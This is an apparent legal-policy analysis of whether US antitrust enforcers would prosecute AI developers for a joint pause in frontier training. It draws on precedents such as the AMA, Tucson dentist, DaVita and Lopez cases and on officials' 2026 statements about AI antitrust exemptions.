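In the 1930s, federal employees in Washington set up Group Health, a non-profit association that provided medical care to members who paid in advance. It employed its own doctors on full-time salaries. This violated the code of ethics of the American Medical Association, whose leaders held that such arrangements let laymen interfere between doctor and patient and would worsen care.

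The government accused the medical association and its Washington affiliate of pressing doctors not to work for Group Health and hospitals not to admit its patients. In December 1938 a grand jury indicted both organizations, along with two smaller medical associations and 21 individuals, some of them officers of the organizations. The charge was conspiracy under Section 3 of the Sherman Act, which applies the same prohibition within the District of Columbia.

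Prosecuting the American Medical Association criminally was bold, because nobody knew whether the Sherman Act covered medicine. The trial judge dismissed the indictment in 1939, holding that a profession is not a trade. An appeals court reinstated it the next year. Miller's opinion for the same court referred to that ruling when it upheld the convictions in *American Medical Ass'n v. United States* (1942).

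In April 1941 a jury convicted the American Medical Association and its Washington affiliate. The two smaller associations and all 21 individuals were acquitted. *Time* reported fines of $2,500 and $1,500, against a maximum of $5,000. The convicted organizations appealed to the Supreme Court and lost 6–0 in *American Medical Association v. United States* (1943). The Court upheld the convictions because Group Health was in business and the defendants had obstructed it, whatever their own occupation. It did not decide whether a doctor's practice is a trade.

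Prosecutors could cite this case to show that sincere professional ethics do not prevent a conviction. The case is a particular problem for O'Keefe's comparison of an AI professional body to the American Medical Association, because a jury convicted the association of a crime for how it enforced its ethics.

The doctors, however, were trying to shut down a competitor that had not agreed to their rules, which developers would not be doing if they only stopped their own training. Their conduct would be much more like the doctors' if they tried to enforce a pause by asking chip suppliers or cloud companies to refuse service to a developer that kept going. That would turn an agreement to produce less into a boycott, and probably make the Division much more willing to prosecute.

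Thurman Arnold, who ran the Division at the time, brought criminal charges far more freely than most of his successors, and often used an indictment to push an industry into accepting a civil decree. Fines were small and prison was unlikely, so an indictment was a less drastic step than it is now. A modern official equally unsure whether the statute applied would probably start with a civil suit.

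### The Tucson dentists

The Department did not prosecute health professionals again until 1990, when a grand jury indicted three dentists and two dental corporations in Tucson, Arizona. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Jury Indicts 3 Tucson Dentists on Price-Fixing Charge* called the case the first criminal crackdown on alleged medical price-fixing in more than fifty years. James Rill, who then led the Division, had made health care a priority and said that doctors were not immune from the rule against fixing prices.

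These facts come from Kozinski's appeals court opinion in *United States v. Alston* (1992). The dentists treated patients in prepaid dental plans. The plans set how much patients paid towards each treatment, and in Tucson those payments had not risen for ten years. Some dentists were losing money on common work such as crowns. Individual dentists had asked the plans for more money, without success.

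About fifty of the dentists then met at the office of one defendant, Lanoy Alston. Afterwards the dentists received a form letter to send to the plans. The letter set out a schedule of minimum payments, and a covering note in Alston's name asked for "100 percent participation". Several dentists sent the letter, and the plans raised their payments to match.

The dentists' main defence was that the plans had asked for the letters. Alston testified that a plan manager had called a higher schedule, already in use in Phoenix, acceptable and had suggested the dentists make a "show of force" to support it. The manager testified that he did not recall this. Because the dentists did not mainly argue that higher payments were good for patients, this case is a weaker test of public-spirited motives than the other two.

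The jury convicted all three. The trial judge had told jurors that good motives were no defence and that they could not consider any justification for fixing the payments. But he then acquitted two of the dentists despite the verdict and ordered a new trial for Alston. He thought the evidence showed that the dentists believed they were working with the plans, and felt that his instructions, though correct, had been too "sterile" to help the jury. It also seemed unfair to him that the government had prosecuted these dentists but brought only a civil case against the lawyers in *Trial Lawyers*.

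The Ninth Circuit agreed with the government on most of the law. It held that the per se rule applied to dentists like anyone else, and it approved the instruction about good motives. It also set aside the two acquittals because a reasonable jury could have convicted. The government could appeal those acquittals because the jury had already found the men guilty, so restoring the verdict required no second trial. The court added that a judge could not second-guess the decision to prosecute without evidence of discrimination or other unconstitutional conduct. But it let the order for Alston's new trial stand and told the trial judge to consider new trials for the other two.

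It upheld that order because the dentists might have believed they were only going along with a schedule that the plans had proposed or approved, in which case they lacked the intent needed for a price-fixing conspiracy. This reasoning excuses people who were mistaken about what was happening, but not people who knew what they were agreeing to and thought it was right.

In an auditor-run pause, a few AI executives might be able to make the same argument, that the auditor had written the terms and the company had simply accepted them. The weakness in the comparison is that the dental plans were in effect bargaining for the customers, whereas an auditor would be working for the developers. The comparison would be better if a large buyer of AI services, such as a government department, insisted on a delay for testing before taking delivery of new models.

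Kozinski ended with advice for a second trial that developers' lawyers would certainly quote. He said the judge should tell the jury exactly what it had to find, and not simply borrow instructions from civil cases. His reasons were that the government had made a crime of "a dispute normally handled as a civil enforcement matter", and that a conviction could ruin the lives and careers of the few people the government had singled out.

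He also thought dentists could take some joint action because the market was unusual. They could complain together about low payments, pool information about their costs to justify a request for more, or negotiate over paperwork, but they could not agree on prices or threaten to leave the plans together. Developers could draw a similar line between discussing the dangers of a race, which is fairly safe legally, and promising each other to stop.

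### What the cases suggest about charging

The Department got involved in all three cases despite the parties' good intentions. It took two of them to criminal trial, and its staff wanted to do the same with the third. Where a court had to decide, it did not accept good intentions as a legal defence.

The type of restraint explains the Department's choice between prosecution and a civil suit a little better than novelty does. The Department prosecuted a boycott and an alleged price-fixing scheme, which are familiar offences, and brought a civil suit over an agreement about the pace of technology, which is not. There are exceptions, such as the ban on discussing fees in *Professional Engineers*, which was close to price-fixing but which the Department challenged in a civil suit. The smog case suggests that novelty leads to a civil suit, and the Division's later written guidance implied the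 same, but the medical association's case was at least as novel and the Department prosecuted it.

On this reading, a pause without a boycott or an agreement on prices resembles the smog case, so a civil suit looks more likely than an indictment. This evidence is modest because it comes mainly from one decision that nobody publicly explained.

The pattern is clearer for individuals. The Department charged none of the car executives, the jury convicted none of the doctors, and the Ninth Circuit left all the dentists' convictions in doubt. Juries and judges seem to have found it easier to condemn an organization than to convict a respectable professional. That should worry a prosecutor who wants to send an AI executive to prison. But there were very few cases, and each had its own problems of proof.

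These three cases were chosen because they resemble a pause, so they also cannot show how often the Department prosecutes agreements of this kind. The Department brings many other cases. *Criminal Antitrust Enforcement* (1993) counted more than a hundred criminal cases in nine months around the time of the dentists' appeal. When prosecutors examine a well-meant agreement and decide not to pursue it, they usually publish nothing, so these decisions are the hardest to find.

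Congress made violating Section 1 a felony in 1974 and has since increased the penalties. The heavier punishment could make officials more reluctant to charge a borderline agreement, but it could also make a criminal case more attractive than it was in 1969.

The Division investigated carmakers again in 2019, after Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California that July to meet stricter emission standards than the first Trump administration wanted. The inquiry examined whether the companies had broken antitrust law. The Division's head, Makan Delrahim, wrote in a newspaper that popular ends did not justify collusion. A Division lawyer later told Congress that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. Delrahim denied that politics was involved. The Division closed the inquiry in February 2020, after about five months, without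 bringing a case.

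## The no-poach and wage-fixing trials

The Division most recently tried to extend criminal prosecution to no-poach agreements, in which employers promise not to solicit or hire each other's workers, and wage-fixing agreements, in which they agree on what to pay workers. It had treated both as civil matters for years before it charged anybody. These prosecutions are a better guide than the smog or medical cases to how a court would handle a pause, because they are recent and the defendants faced the same penalties AI executives would.

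### From civil suits to indictments

In 2010 the Division sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies for agreeing not to cold-call each other's staff. All six settled without paying a fine. In October 2016 the Division and the FTC published guidance warning human resources professionals that the Justice Department "intends to proceed criminally against naked wage-fixing or no-poaching agreements" (quoted in National Law Review).

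Congress had not changed the statute. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Views and Lessons from the Trenches of the First Criminal No-Poach Trial* (2022), by lawyers who defended one of the executives later charged, criticizes the Division for making the change without a new law, executive order or court ruling.

The Division treated its October 2016 announcement as a dividing line. In 2018 it found that two makers of railway equipment had agreed not to hire each other's workers, and it brought only a civil suit because they had stopped before the announcement. If it handled pauses the same way, which it is not obliged to do, it would first announce that it regarded them as criminal and then charge only developers that continued afterwards.

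The first indictment came in December 2020, at the end of the first Trump administration, against Neeraj Jindal, the former owner of a Texas company that supplied physical therapists. Jones Day's *DOJ Brings First Criminal Charges for Wage Fixing* (2020) describes an alleged agreement among competing owners, between March and August 2017, to cut the therapists' pay. A month later a grand jury indicted Surgical Care Affiliates, which runs outpatient surgery centres, over hiring. Axinn's *A Labor of Love* counts seven cases in all. The Biden administration continued the programme despite the change of party, which is relevant to a pause that might outlast an administration.

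### The charge against DaVita

In July 2021, a grand jury in Colorado indicted DaVita, which runs dialysis clinics across the United States, and Kent Thiry, its chief executive until 2019. A revised indictment that November charged three conspiracies, each with a company run by a former DaVita executive: Surgical Care Affiliates, Radiology Partners and Hazel Health.

According to *Ex-DaVita CEO's 'Feelings' Drove No-Poach Crimes, DOJ Says* (Salvatore, 2022), prosecutors alleged that the three companies agreed not to approach DaVita's employees. A DaVita employee who applied anyway allegedly had to tell their boss before receiving an offer. The alleged agreement with Surgical Care Affiliates covered only senior employees and also barred DaVita from approaching Surgical Care Affiliates' senior employees.

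The defendants asked Judge R. Brooke Jackson to dismiss the case. Employers have always been able to hire people who apply, and according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gets a No-Poach Win, But Convictions Are Difficult*, the defence compared these agreements to a promise not to go knocking on doors. No court had held such a promise illegal per se.

Judge Jackson refused to dismiss the charges against DaVita in January 2022. Competition Policy International's *DaVita Must Face DOJ's Criminal Antitrust Charges* quotes his acknowledgment that there were "no cases perfectly analogous to this case". He reasoned that people keep finding new ways to divide markets or fix prices, so there has to be a first case for each. According to Clifford Chance's *Federal Court Holds No Poach Agreement Can Constitute Criminal Violation* (2022), no court had previously held that an agreement not to solicit employees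 could be a per se crime.

Jackson held only that such agreements are illegal per se when they allocate a market, meaning that they divide up workers much as a cartel divides up customers. He was also uneasy about the effect of that classification on the verdict. If he called the conduct per se illegal, he told the lawyers at a hearing, "in effect, I'm deciding that these people are guilty".

### What the jury had to find

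Jackson addressed that worry in the jury instructions. In his *Order Resolving Disputes on Proposed Jury Instructions* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2022), he confirmed that prosecutors must prove the defendants' purpose was to allocate the market for employees. Proving only the agreement's existence and terms would not be enough.

Prosecutors objected to the word "market", noting that judges in earlier customer-allocation trials had not used it. Jackson kept it because the case was novel and he did not want to expand the traditional per se category by accident.

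He also held that companies allocate a market only if they end "meaningful competition" in it. He rejected the defence's stricter rule, under which any remaining competition would defeat the charge, so the defendants could still be convicted even if a few employees had moved between the companies. The government also did not have to define the market's boundaries or show that the companies had divided all of it.

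DaVita also wanted to show that some employees who told their bosses about an outside opportunity received raises and promotions. Prosecutors called this an attempt to justify the agreement, and compared it to robbing a bank to feed starving children.

Jackson found the example helpful and mostly agreed. He drafted an instruction telling jurors that good intentions and good results were not for them to judge, and that allocating the market need not have been the only purpose. But he let the evidence in, because pay raises might suggest that the defendants had been trying to do something other than allocate the market.

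### The acquittal

The trial began in Denver on 4 April 2022, and jurors submitted about sixty written questions over the next eight days. A recruiter from Surgical Care Affiliates testified that 80% to 90% of executive hiring starts with the employer approaching the candidate, so a ban on approaches mattered a great deal. Prosecutors also had emails that Thiry had sent to the other chief executives when he heard they were recruiting, including one about a human resources employee.

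Some witnesses said their companies had gone along to spare Thiry's feelings. One prosecutor told the jury, "There's not a bro code exception to the Sherman Act," and another said that hurt feelings were a motive for the crime and did not excuse it.

DaVita employees had moved to the other companies while the alleged agreements were in force, and prosecutors conceded that the agreements had not blocked every move. Only one alleged victim testified, a young analyst named Elliot Holder. He had withdrawn from a job at Radiology Partners in 2016 when he learned that he would first have to tell his bosses. He was then promoted several times at DaVita and later left for another company. DaVita's lawyer, Jack Dodds, told the jury that Holder was not a victim.

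Axios' *Jury deliberations begin for criminal trial of Kent Thiry, DaVita* (2022) reports that defence lawyers admitted Thiry had "behaved badly". Dodds called some of the conduct obnoxious, but said the rule about telling the boss gave managers a chance to make a better offer, which is a form of competition. Returning to the judge's instruction, he said the government had to prove an intent to end meaningful competition: "Not slowing it down. Not making it harder."

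During deliberations, the jurors asked what "meaningful competition" meant. According to McDermott, Jackson told them it essentially meant significant competition, or competition of consequence. The jury acquitted both defendants on all three counts on 15 April, according to the docket in *USA v. DaVita Inc. et al*.

Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure that the instruction decided the case, but their question suggests that it mattered. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Prosecutions in Employment Related Antitrust Suits Fall Flat* argues that the instruction required more evidence than the per se standard usually does. A month after the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) told a court hearing a private suit over some of the same agreements that the verdicts did not undermine its legal theory. That was correct, because an acquittal sets no precedent and Jackson's earlier ruling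 still stood.

### The other labor cases

| Case and court | Alleged agreement | Outcome | Reason or main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jindal*, Eastern District of Texas | Staffing companies would cut physical therapists' pay | In April 2022 a jury acquitted Jindal and a colleague of wage-fixing but convicted Jindal of obstruction | The defence said the owners had discussed cuts but never agreed on them |
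| *Manahe*, District of Maine | Home care agencies would cap pay and not hire each other's workers | In March 2023 a jury acquitted four agency operators | The defence said talks had never led to a deal |
| *Patel*, District of Connecticut | Aerospace contractors would limit hiring of each other's engineers | In April 2023 the judge acquitted six defendants during the trial | The agreement had many exceptions, and engineers kept moving |
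| *Surgical Care Affiliates*, Northern District of Texas | The company would not exchange approaches to senior staff with DaVita and one other employer | The Division dropped the case in November 2023 | By then it had lost four labor trials |
| *VDA* and *Hee*, District of Nevada | Two staffing companies would not compete for school nurses or raise their pay | VDA pleaded guilty in October 2022, and Ryan Hee, a former manager, entered pretrial diversion | No trial |
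| *Lopez*, District of Nevada | Home care agencies would hold down nurses' pay | In April 2025 a jury convicted Eduardo Lopez of wage-fixing and fraud | Texts, recordings and a confession |

Fifteen defendants, including DaVita and Thiry, went to trial on these antitrust charges, and one was convicted. VDA's plea, which Troutman describes as the Division's first conviction for a labor-side violation of Section 1, cost the company $134,000 in fines and restitution. Hee's diversion, under which the government would drop the charge if he met certain conditions, was not a conviction.

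The two early wage cases were mostly about whether an agreement existed. *Economic Evidence in Criminal Labor Cases* describes how the defendants in Maine showed that they had not lowered wages and argued that they had therefore made no agreement. Breaking a wage-fixing agreement is not a legal defence, but a jury might understandably doubt that people had made a deal that none of them kept.

*Patel* turned on whether an admitted arrangement was serious enough to count as market allocation. Judge Victor Bolden refused to dismiss the indictment in December 2022, but after hearing the prosecution's evidence, he ruled that no reasonable jury could find a market allocation. The arrangement's exceptions were so broad, and hiring between the companies so frequent, that he found meaningful competition had continued. Because he ruled before the jury reached a verdict, the Division could not appeal.

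Judges in Texas, Colorado, Maine and Connecticut let the per se theory go to trial, but the Division lost all four cases on the evidence. Those acquittals kept the theory from reaching the appeals courts. Ten years after the guidance, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a no-poach agreement can be a per se crime.

### Chicken prices

The Division was also losing more ordinary cases at the time, which suggests that the novelty of the no-poach and wage-fixing charges was not the only problem. In 2020 and 2021 it charged chicken-industry executives with fixing prices and rigging bids for broilers, the birds that restaurants and supermarkets buy. Pilgrim's Pride, one of the largest producers, pleaded guilty and paid about $108 million.

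Ten executives went to trial in Denver, in the same courthouse as DaVita. Two successive juries failed to reach a verdict. The prospect of a third trial troubled the judge enough that he called in Jonathan Kanter, the head of the Division, to explain it. Prosecutors dropped the charges against five of the men and retried the other five. The third jury acquitted all five in July 2022.

The question in those trials was whether executives who had swapped price information had also agreed on prices, since nobody doubted that price-fixing is a crime. WilmerHale's *During a Difficult Week for the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division* describes the earlier acquittal of the firm's client Rohan Ramchandani, a Citibank currency trader. His lawyers told jurors that the traders' conduct was common in the industry and had a useful purpose.

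NYU's *DOJ Secures First Criminal Conviction in Wage-Fixing Case* reports one conviction among thirty defendants tried under Section 1 since 2020. That count seems to leave out Brewbaker, whose antitrust conviction was overturned on appeal, and it predates the Division's win against Sioux Erosion Control in September 2026.

The no-poach losses are weaker evidence about new theories than they first appear, because some of them probably reflect how hard it is to convict business executives of any agreement they deny making.

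### How a pause trial would compare

The labor cases suggest that if the Division charged developers over a pause, it would have a decent chance of getting to trial. Judges were willing to place an unfamiliar agreement in a familiar category when the indictment described it that way. But they made those rulings before *Brewbaker*, and a judge today might look harder at whether the category fits.

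Prosecutors who got to trial might face a harder case, because a judge who shared Jackson's caution could admit more of the safety evidence. If a developer's safety staff had written a memo warning about the next model, the defence could offer it to show what the executives intended, though not to justify the pause.

Evidence of a safety purpose would help developers less than DaVita's evidence helped DaVita. DaVita could describe a purpose that did not depend on reducing competition, since a manager who hears that an employee may leave can offer more money. Developers in a pause would be trying to prevent a disaster by training less. The restriction would be the means to the good end, so the bank robbery example fits them better than it fitted DaVita.

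A full halt would also take away the most useful fact for the defense in *DaVita* and *Patel*, that employees kept changing jobs. If four developers all stopped frontier training for six months, they would have no frontier runs to point to. Saying that they still competed on price, speed and features would be a poor answer, because of an older decision that Jackson's order cites. The court in that case imagined companies that gave one of them the Bronx, another Brooklyn and a third Queens, but kept competing in Manhattan. Their competition in Manhattan would not excuse dividing up the other boroughs.

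Developers might not get the "meaningful competition" instruction. Jackson took it from the definition of market allocation, and prosecutors who charged a pause as an output restriction would argue that it did not apply. The defence would answer that a new kind of charge needs the same safeguard, and a judge could rule for either side.

Dodds's line about slowing down suggests a more promising defence for developers that agree to something less than a halt. Developers that agreed to leave eight weeks between large training runs would still be competing, and a jury given an instruction like Jackson's could quite easily find that they were. The jury would have more trouble finding that competition had continued under a ban on all frontier training.

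Whether the terms are in writing matters at least as much. The *Jindal* and *Manahe* juries acquitted defendants who said they had talked but never agreed, and developers that signed a mutual pause agreement could not use that defence.

Jurors can acquit a defendant who isn't sympathetic. In Denver, they acquitted a wealthy executive whose own lawyers would not defend his manners. AI executives may not be popular either, but preventing a catastrophe is a better reason for an agreement than keeping staff. Prosecutors would also struggle to find a victim. Holder lost a specific job opportunity, while a subscriber who waited six months for a better chatbot would have a much vaguer complaint. A sick person hoping for a new treatment would be a stronger witness, but prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that the delayed model would have provided one.

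### The case the Division won

*Lopez* shows that the Division can win a labor case. In 2016 Eduardo Lopez managed one of the three agencies that controlled about 90% of home nursing in Las Vegas. Nevada's Medicaid programme announced its first increase in payments to agencies in seven years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Answering Brief for the United States* (2026) says that one competitor, Maxim, stood to gain roughly $500,000 a year if nurses' wages stayed the same.

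Eight days after the announcement, Lopez had lunch with the managers of the other two agencies. He then texted his boss that they had "a mutual agreement" to stay within the same hourly rate. That September, Dan Lubinsky, Maxim's manager, texted Lopez to suggest $27 to $30 an hour for registered nurses, and Lopez answered, "Sounds like a deal."

The arrangement lasted about three years, until Lubinsky learned in May 2019 that Lopez was paying up to $33. Maxim's lawyers found out about the arrangement within months and reported it to the Division, and Lubinsky began recording his conversations with Lopez for the FBI. At one lunch, he recorded Lopez comparing nurses who changed jobs for better pay to "hookers". Lopez later admitted to agents that the agencies had kept wages within a dollar of each other.

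Lopez had also sold his agency without telling the buyer about the investigation, so prosecutors added five counts of wire fraud. The jury convicted him on all counts on 14 April 2025. In November the judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $550,000 fine, and ordered him to pay about $2.5 million in restitution and forfeit nearly $10.5 million.

The fraud probably accounts for much of that sentence. The judge used the $10.5 million Lopez received from the sale to calculate his offence level under the guidelines, and the restitution goes to the buyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud*. It is hard to say what sentence he would have received for fixing wages alone.

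Lopez's appeal will not settle much about new theories either. *Economic Evidence in Criminal Labor Cases* notes that he did not contest the per se rule before trial. According to the government's July 2026 brief, he doesn't dispute that the evidence was sufficient. He objects mainly to how the trial was run and to the financial penalties. *9th Circ. Denies Bail Pending Nurse Wage-Fixing Appeal* (Koenig, 2026) reported in March that the Ninth Circuit had refused to release him while he appeals. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December.

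Wage-fixing is also easier to prosecute than no-poach agreements. An agreement on pay is an agreement on a price, and JD Supra's *DOJ Obtains First Wage-Fixing Trial Conviction* notes that judges and juries have found it harder to see a no-poach agreement as dividing a market. A pause doesn't set a price, so in this respect it is closer to the cases that the Division lost. No jury appears to have convicted anyone over a no-poach agreement alone.

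The Division kept prosecuting despite its losses. It went ahead with the Maine and Connecticut trials after the two acquittals of April 2022, and it obtained the Lopez indictment in March 2023, the month the Maine jury acquitted. Hall Render's *DOJ Continues Criminal Labor Antitrust Enforcement Despite Recent Prosecution Setbacks* (2023) took this as a sign that the Division was not easing enforcement. In January 2025 the Division and the FTC replaced the 2016 guidance with new guidelines on workers that kept the warning about criminal charges. The next month the FTC's chair announced a joint task force on labor, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *DOJ Secures Conviction in a Criminal Antitrust Labor Market Trial*.

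The Division has since been more cautious in practice than in its statements. In March 2026 Axinn noted that *Lopez*, filed three years earlier, was still the last labor case the Division had charged. Axinn expects prosecutors to look for similar cases, with text messages, recordings, victim testimony and a fraud charge alongside the antitrust one, but thinks that combination will be hard to find again.

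An openly published pause would give prosecutors almost none of this except the agreement, though a secret one could give them much more. If a developer privately promised its rivals to hold back its next model, then sold shares to investors who thought the model was on schedule, prosecutors could also charge the fraud and would have a much easier case to present.

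## What officials have said and what they could do instead of indicting

After its losses in no-poach cases, the Division would have good reason to consider something short of an indictment if developers agreed to pause. Its choice would depend a lot on who was in charge, and the leadership changed twice in the first half of 2026.

### Who would make the decision

A Senate-confirmed assistant attorney general normally runs the Division and has the final say on its indictments. Gail Slater held the job for less than a year. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that she lost it after lobbyists bypassed the antitrust staff and pressured her to drop a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. Omeed Assefi, who took over as acting head, said he was "very proud" of the Department's settlement with the company. Several states continued the case,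 and in April a jury found that Live Nation had broken the law.

Assefi discussed cooperation between AI companies at a conference in Washington on 16 April. He said the Division wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also to make sure companies weren't breaking the law when they shared information or worked together. He was open to "creative solutions", provided the Division could still crack down on unlawful collaborations.

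The question came up because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Assefi declined to discuss that project. He spoke five months before Amodei's essay, so his remarks show a general willingness to listen, but developers can learn very little from them about a pause.

In late June, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the Department's third-ranking official, took over direct oversight of the Division. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that there was no formal announcement, no White House action and no consultation with the Senate. Woodward was previously a defence lawyer whose clients included Walt Nauta, an aide to President Trump.

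On 17 September Woodward defended political appointees' role in antitrust enforcement. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. A recommendation from career prosecutors may therefore count for less than it once did. That could hurt or help developers, since political appointees can also refuse to bring a case that the staff want, as they did with the carmakers in 1969.

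Woodward still appeared to be in charge in early December 2026, and no Senate-confirmed successor to Slater appeared to have taken office. Woodward or the attorney general would probably decide how to respond to a pause.

### What officials said about the waiver

The first reaction from the administration came three days after Amodei's essay. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson called this a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

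Two Republican senators were blunter the same day, at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the FBI's director. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly. If they were about to destroy the world, he said, "How about, stop." Josh Hawley said he would "absolutely not" consent to an antitrust exemption that let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Both quotations come from a Politico report reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026).

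On CNBC the following week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give the AI companies what he called a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Bessent's phrase is broader and may also refer to responsibility for accidents. Bessent also said of the companies, "They can slow down any time they want to."

In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 attributes the phrase to the administration without naming the official who used it.

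None of these people threatened to prosecute anyone. Refusing an exemption leaves the existing law in place, and under that law the Division can sue, indict or do nothing. Bessent and Cruz seemed to want the developers to stop, though each was apparently thinking of companies that stop on their own. A defence lawyer would quote them, but such remarks offer little legal protection.

President Trump came closest to making a threat. A few days after Amodei's essay, he posted that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'" The parts of the post that Pringle quotes don't mention antitrust law or a pause.

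On the other side, a senior official said on 17 September that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. This is the most useful statement for developers because it concerns enforcement, not an exemption. The summary of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* identifies the speaker only as "a top U.S. official". It could be Woodward, who spoke about antitrust the same day, but that is a guess. The official did not say that a joint halt would be acceptable, but the remark suggests that the Division would listen to developers who brought it a plan.

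### No reported investigation

By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a Division investigation, subpoena or court filing about the slowdown. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because grand juries work in secret and the Division often says nothing about civil inquiries until it files a case.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it sent both companies subpoenas about recent security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Lau and colleagues. This is a consumer-protection inquiry with no reported connection to antitrust. It could still turn up evidence relevant to an antitrust case, because internal documents about safeguards may well mention what other developers had agreed to do, and the FTC can share evidence with the Justice Department for law enforcement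 purposes.

### What would influence the choice

Suspicion of the companies' motives would push the Division towards charges. Motive matters little in proving a per se offence, but prosecutors choose whom to charge, and an official who agrees with Ferguson would see a pause as market leaders protecting themselves. As recently as August, Ferguson was fairly relaxed about AI developers, calling competition among them "pretty ferocious" and seeing greater risks in the supply of chips, power and construction (Casper, 2026). In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had similarly called it "a blessing" to have at least five frontier developers that keep overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

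Both men in effect argued that antitrust enforcers could leave AI alone because its developers competed so hard, and that reason would no longer hold if the developers paused together.

These officials have also dealt with agreements that serve a public purpose. In May 2025, the Division and the FTC filed a brief supporting Texas and other states in a suit against three large asset managers. The states alleged that the managers had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production in the name of climate goals. The agencies did not accept that environmental aims exempted the conduct from antitrust law. However, the suit was civil, and nobody faced criminal charges.

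Rivalry with China is harder to weigh. Slater argued in a 2025 speech that open markets would "help America lead the global race for AI", and an official who believed this might think a pause would help Chinese developers. But that is mainly a reason to end a pause quickly. An indictment would not do that very well, because the trial might start a year or two later, and the heads of the leading American companies would spend the intervening time preparing their defence.

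Political direction could also lead prosecutors to charge one developer in particular. The administration already has a dispute with Anthropic, which is challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. Lau and colleagues note that Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. A conspiracy needs at least two members, but prosecutors don't have to charge them all. They could indict one developer and use the others as witnesses.

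If the president had publicly attacked the defendant, its lawyers would ask the judge to dismiss the case as vindictive or selective prosecution. Such motions rarely succeed because courts presume that prosecutors act properly, but the president's attacks would make this one stronger than most.

The Division has several reasons to hold back. The administration persuaded the same companies to sign the Accord, and indicting them a few months later for being too cautious would look strange. Its security agencies also need the companies' cooperation. On 16 October the National Security Agency's AI centre and two other federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. Those agencies would presumably worry that a prosecution would make developers' lawyers object to sharing any information.

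The government also has other ways to control what developers release, and has used them to slow a developer down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's unpublished framework for new models as de facto licensing. A jury might reasonably wonder why a delay was good policy when officials ordered it and a felony when companies agreed on it. (The legal answer is that officials have authority to restrict exports and competitors have none to restrict each other, but prosecutors would have to explain that.)

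Staffing is another constraint. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that departures have made the remaining staff more cautious. The article also says that the Division's chief, apparently Assefi, said before leaving that applicants no longer needed the substantial profile the agency used to require. An unprecedented prosecution of four of the world's best-funded companies would be difficult for an inexperienced team.

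On balance, these considerations give the administration a stronger reason to stop a pause than to punish the people who agreed to it. It has several ways to stop one without indicting anyone.

### A public warning

The easiest alternative to an indictment is a speech or letter in which the head of the Antitrust Division says that it would treat an agreement to halt training as a crime. This could take effect within a day. It would work best before anybody had signed, because few boards would approve an agreement that prosecutors had just called criminal. An indictment would come after the agreement, when the developers may already have paused and resumed.

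A warning would also strengthen any later prosecution, because developers that went ahead with a joint pause could no longer claim the law had surprised them. The Division's 2016 announcement on no-poach agreements served the same purpose.

If the Division gave only a vague warning, such as that it was watching "coordination on safety", cautious lawyers might tell developers to give up joint testing as well as a pause. The Division would give a more useful warning by naming the term it objected to, such as a promise to stop training when a competitor's model fails a test.

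### New guidelines

On 23 February 2026 the Division and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* explains that the agencies had withdrawn the old guidelines partly because these did not address fast-changing technologies such as AI.

The comment period was due to close on 24 April (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute dated its comments 21 May, so the agencies probably extended the deadline or accepted late submissions. The agencies did not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether AI safety cooperation needed clearer guidance.

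Officials could use guidelines to tell developers what they *may* do, which no criminal case can accomplish. A guilty verdict would establish that one agreement was a crime but leave every milder arrangement in doubt. In guidelines, officials could approve shared safety tests and warnings about dangerous capabilities, and set conditions for a short pause while an auditor repeats a test.

They might not go that far. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reported in April that the agencies were still focused on cases about competitors sharing sensitive information, though they had taken a new interest in guidance. American Action Forum wants the agencies to apply the rule of reason to voluntary standards for model testing that outside organizations help to develop. But it says the standards that usually help competition are those "not designed to exclude firms or suppress innovation",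 and it would be hard to describe a joint halt that way. Guidelines also do not bind judges or private plaintiffs, and a later administration can withdraw them, as happened in 2024.

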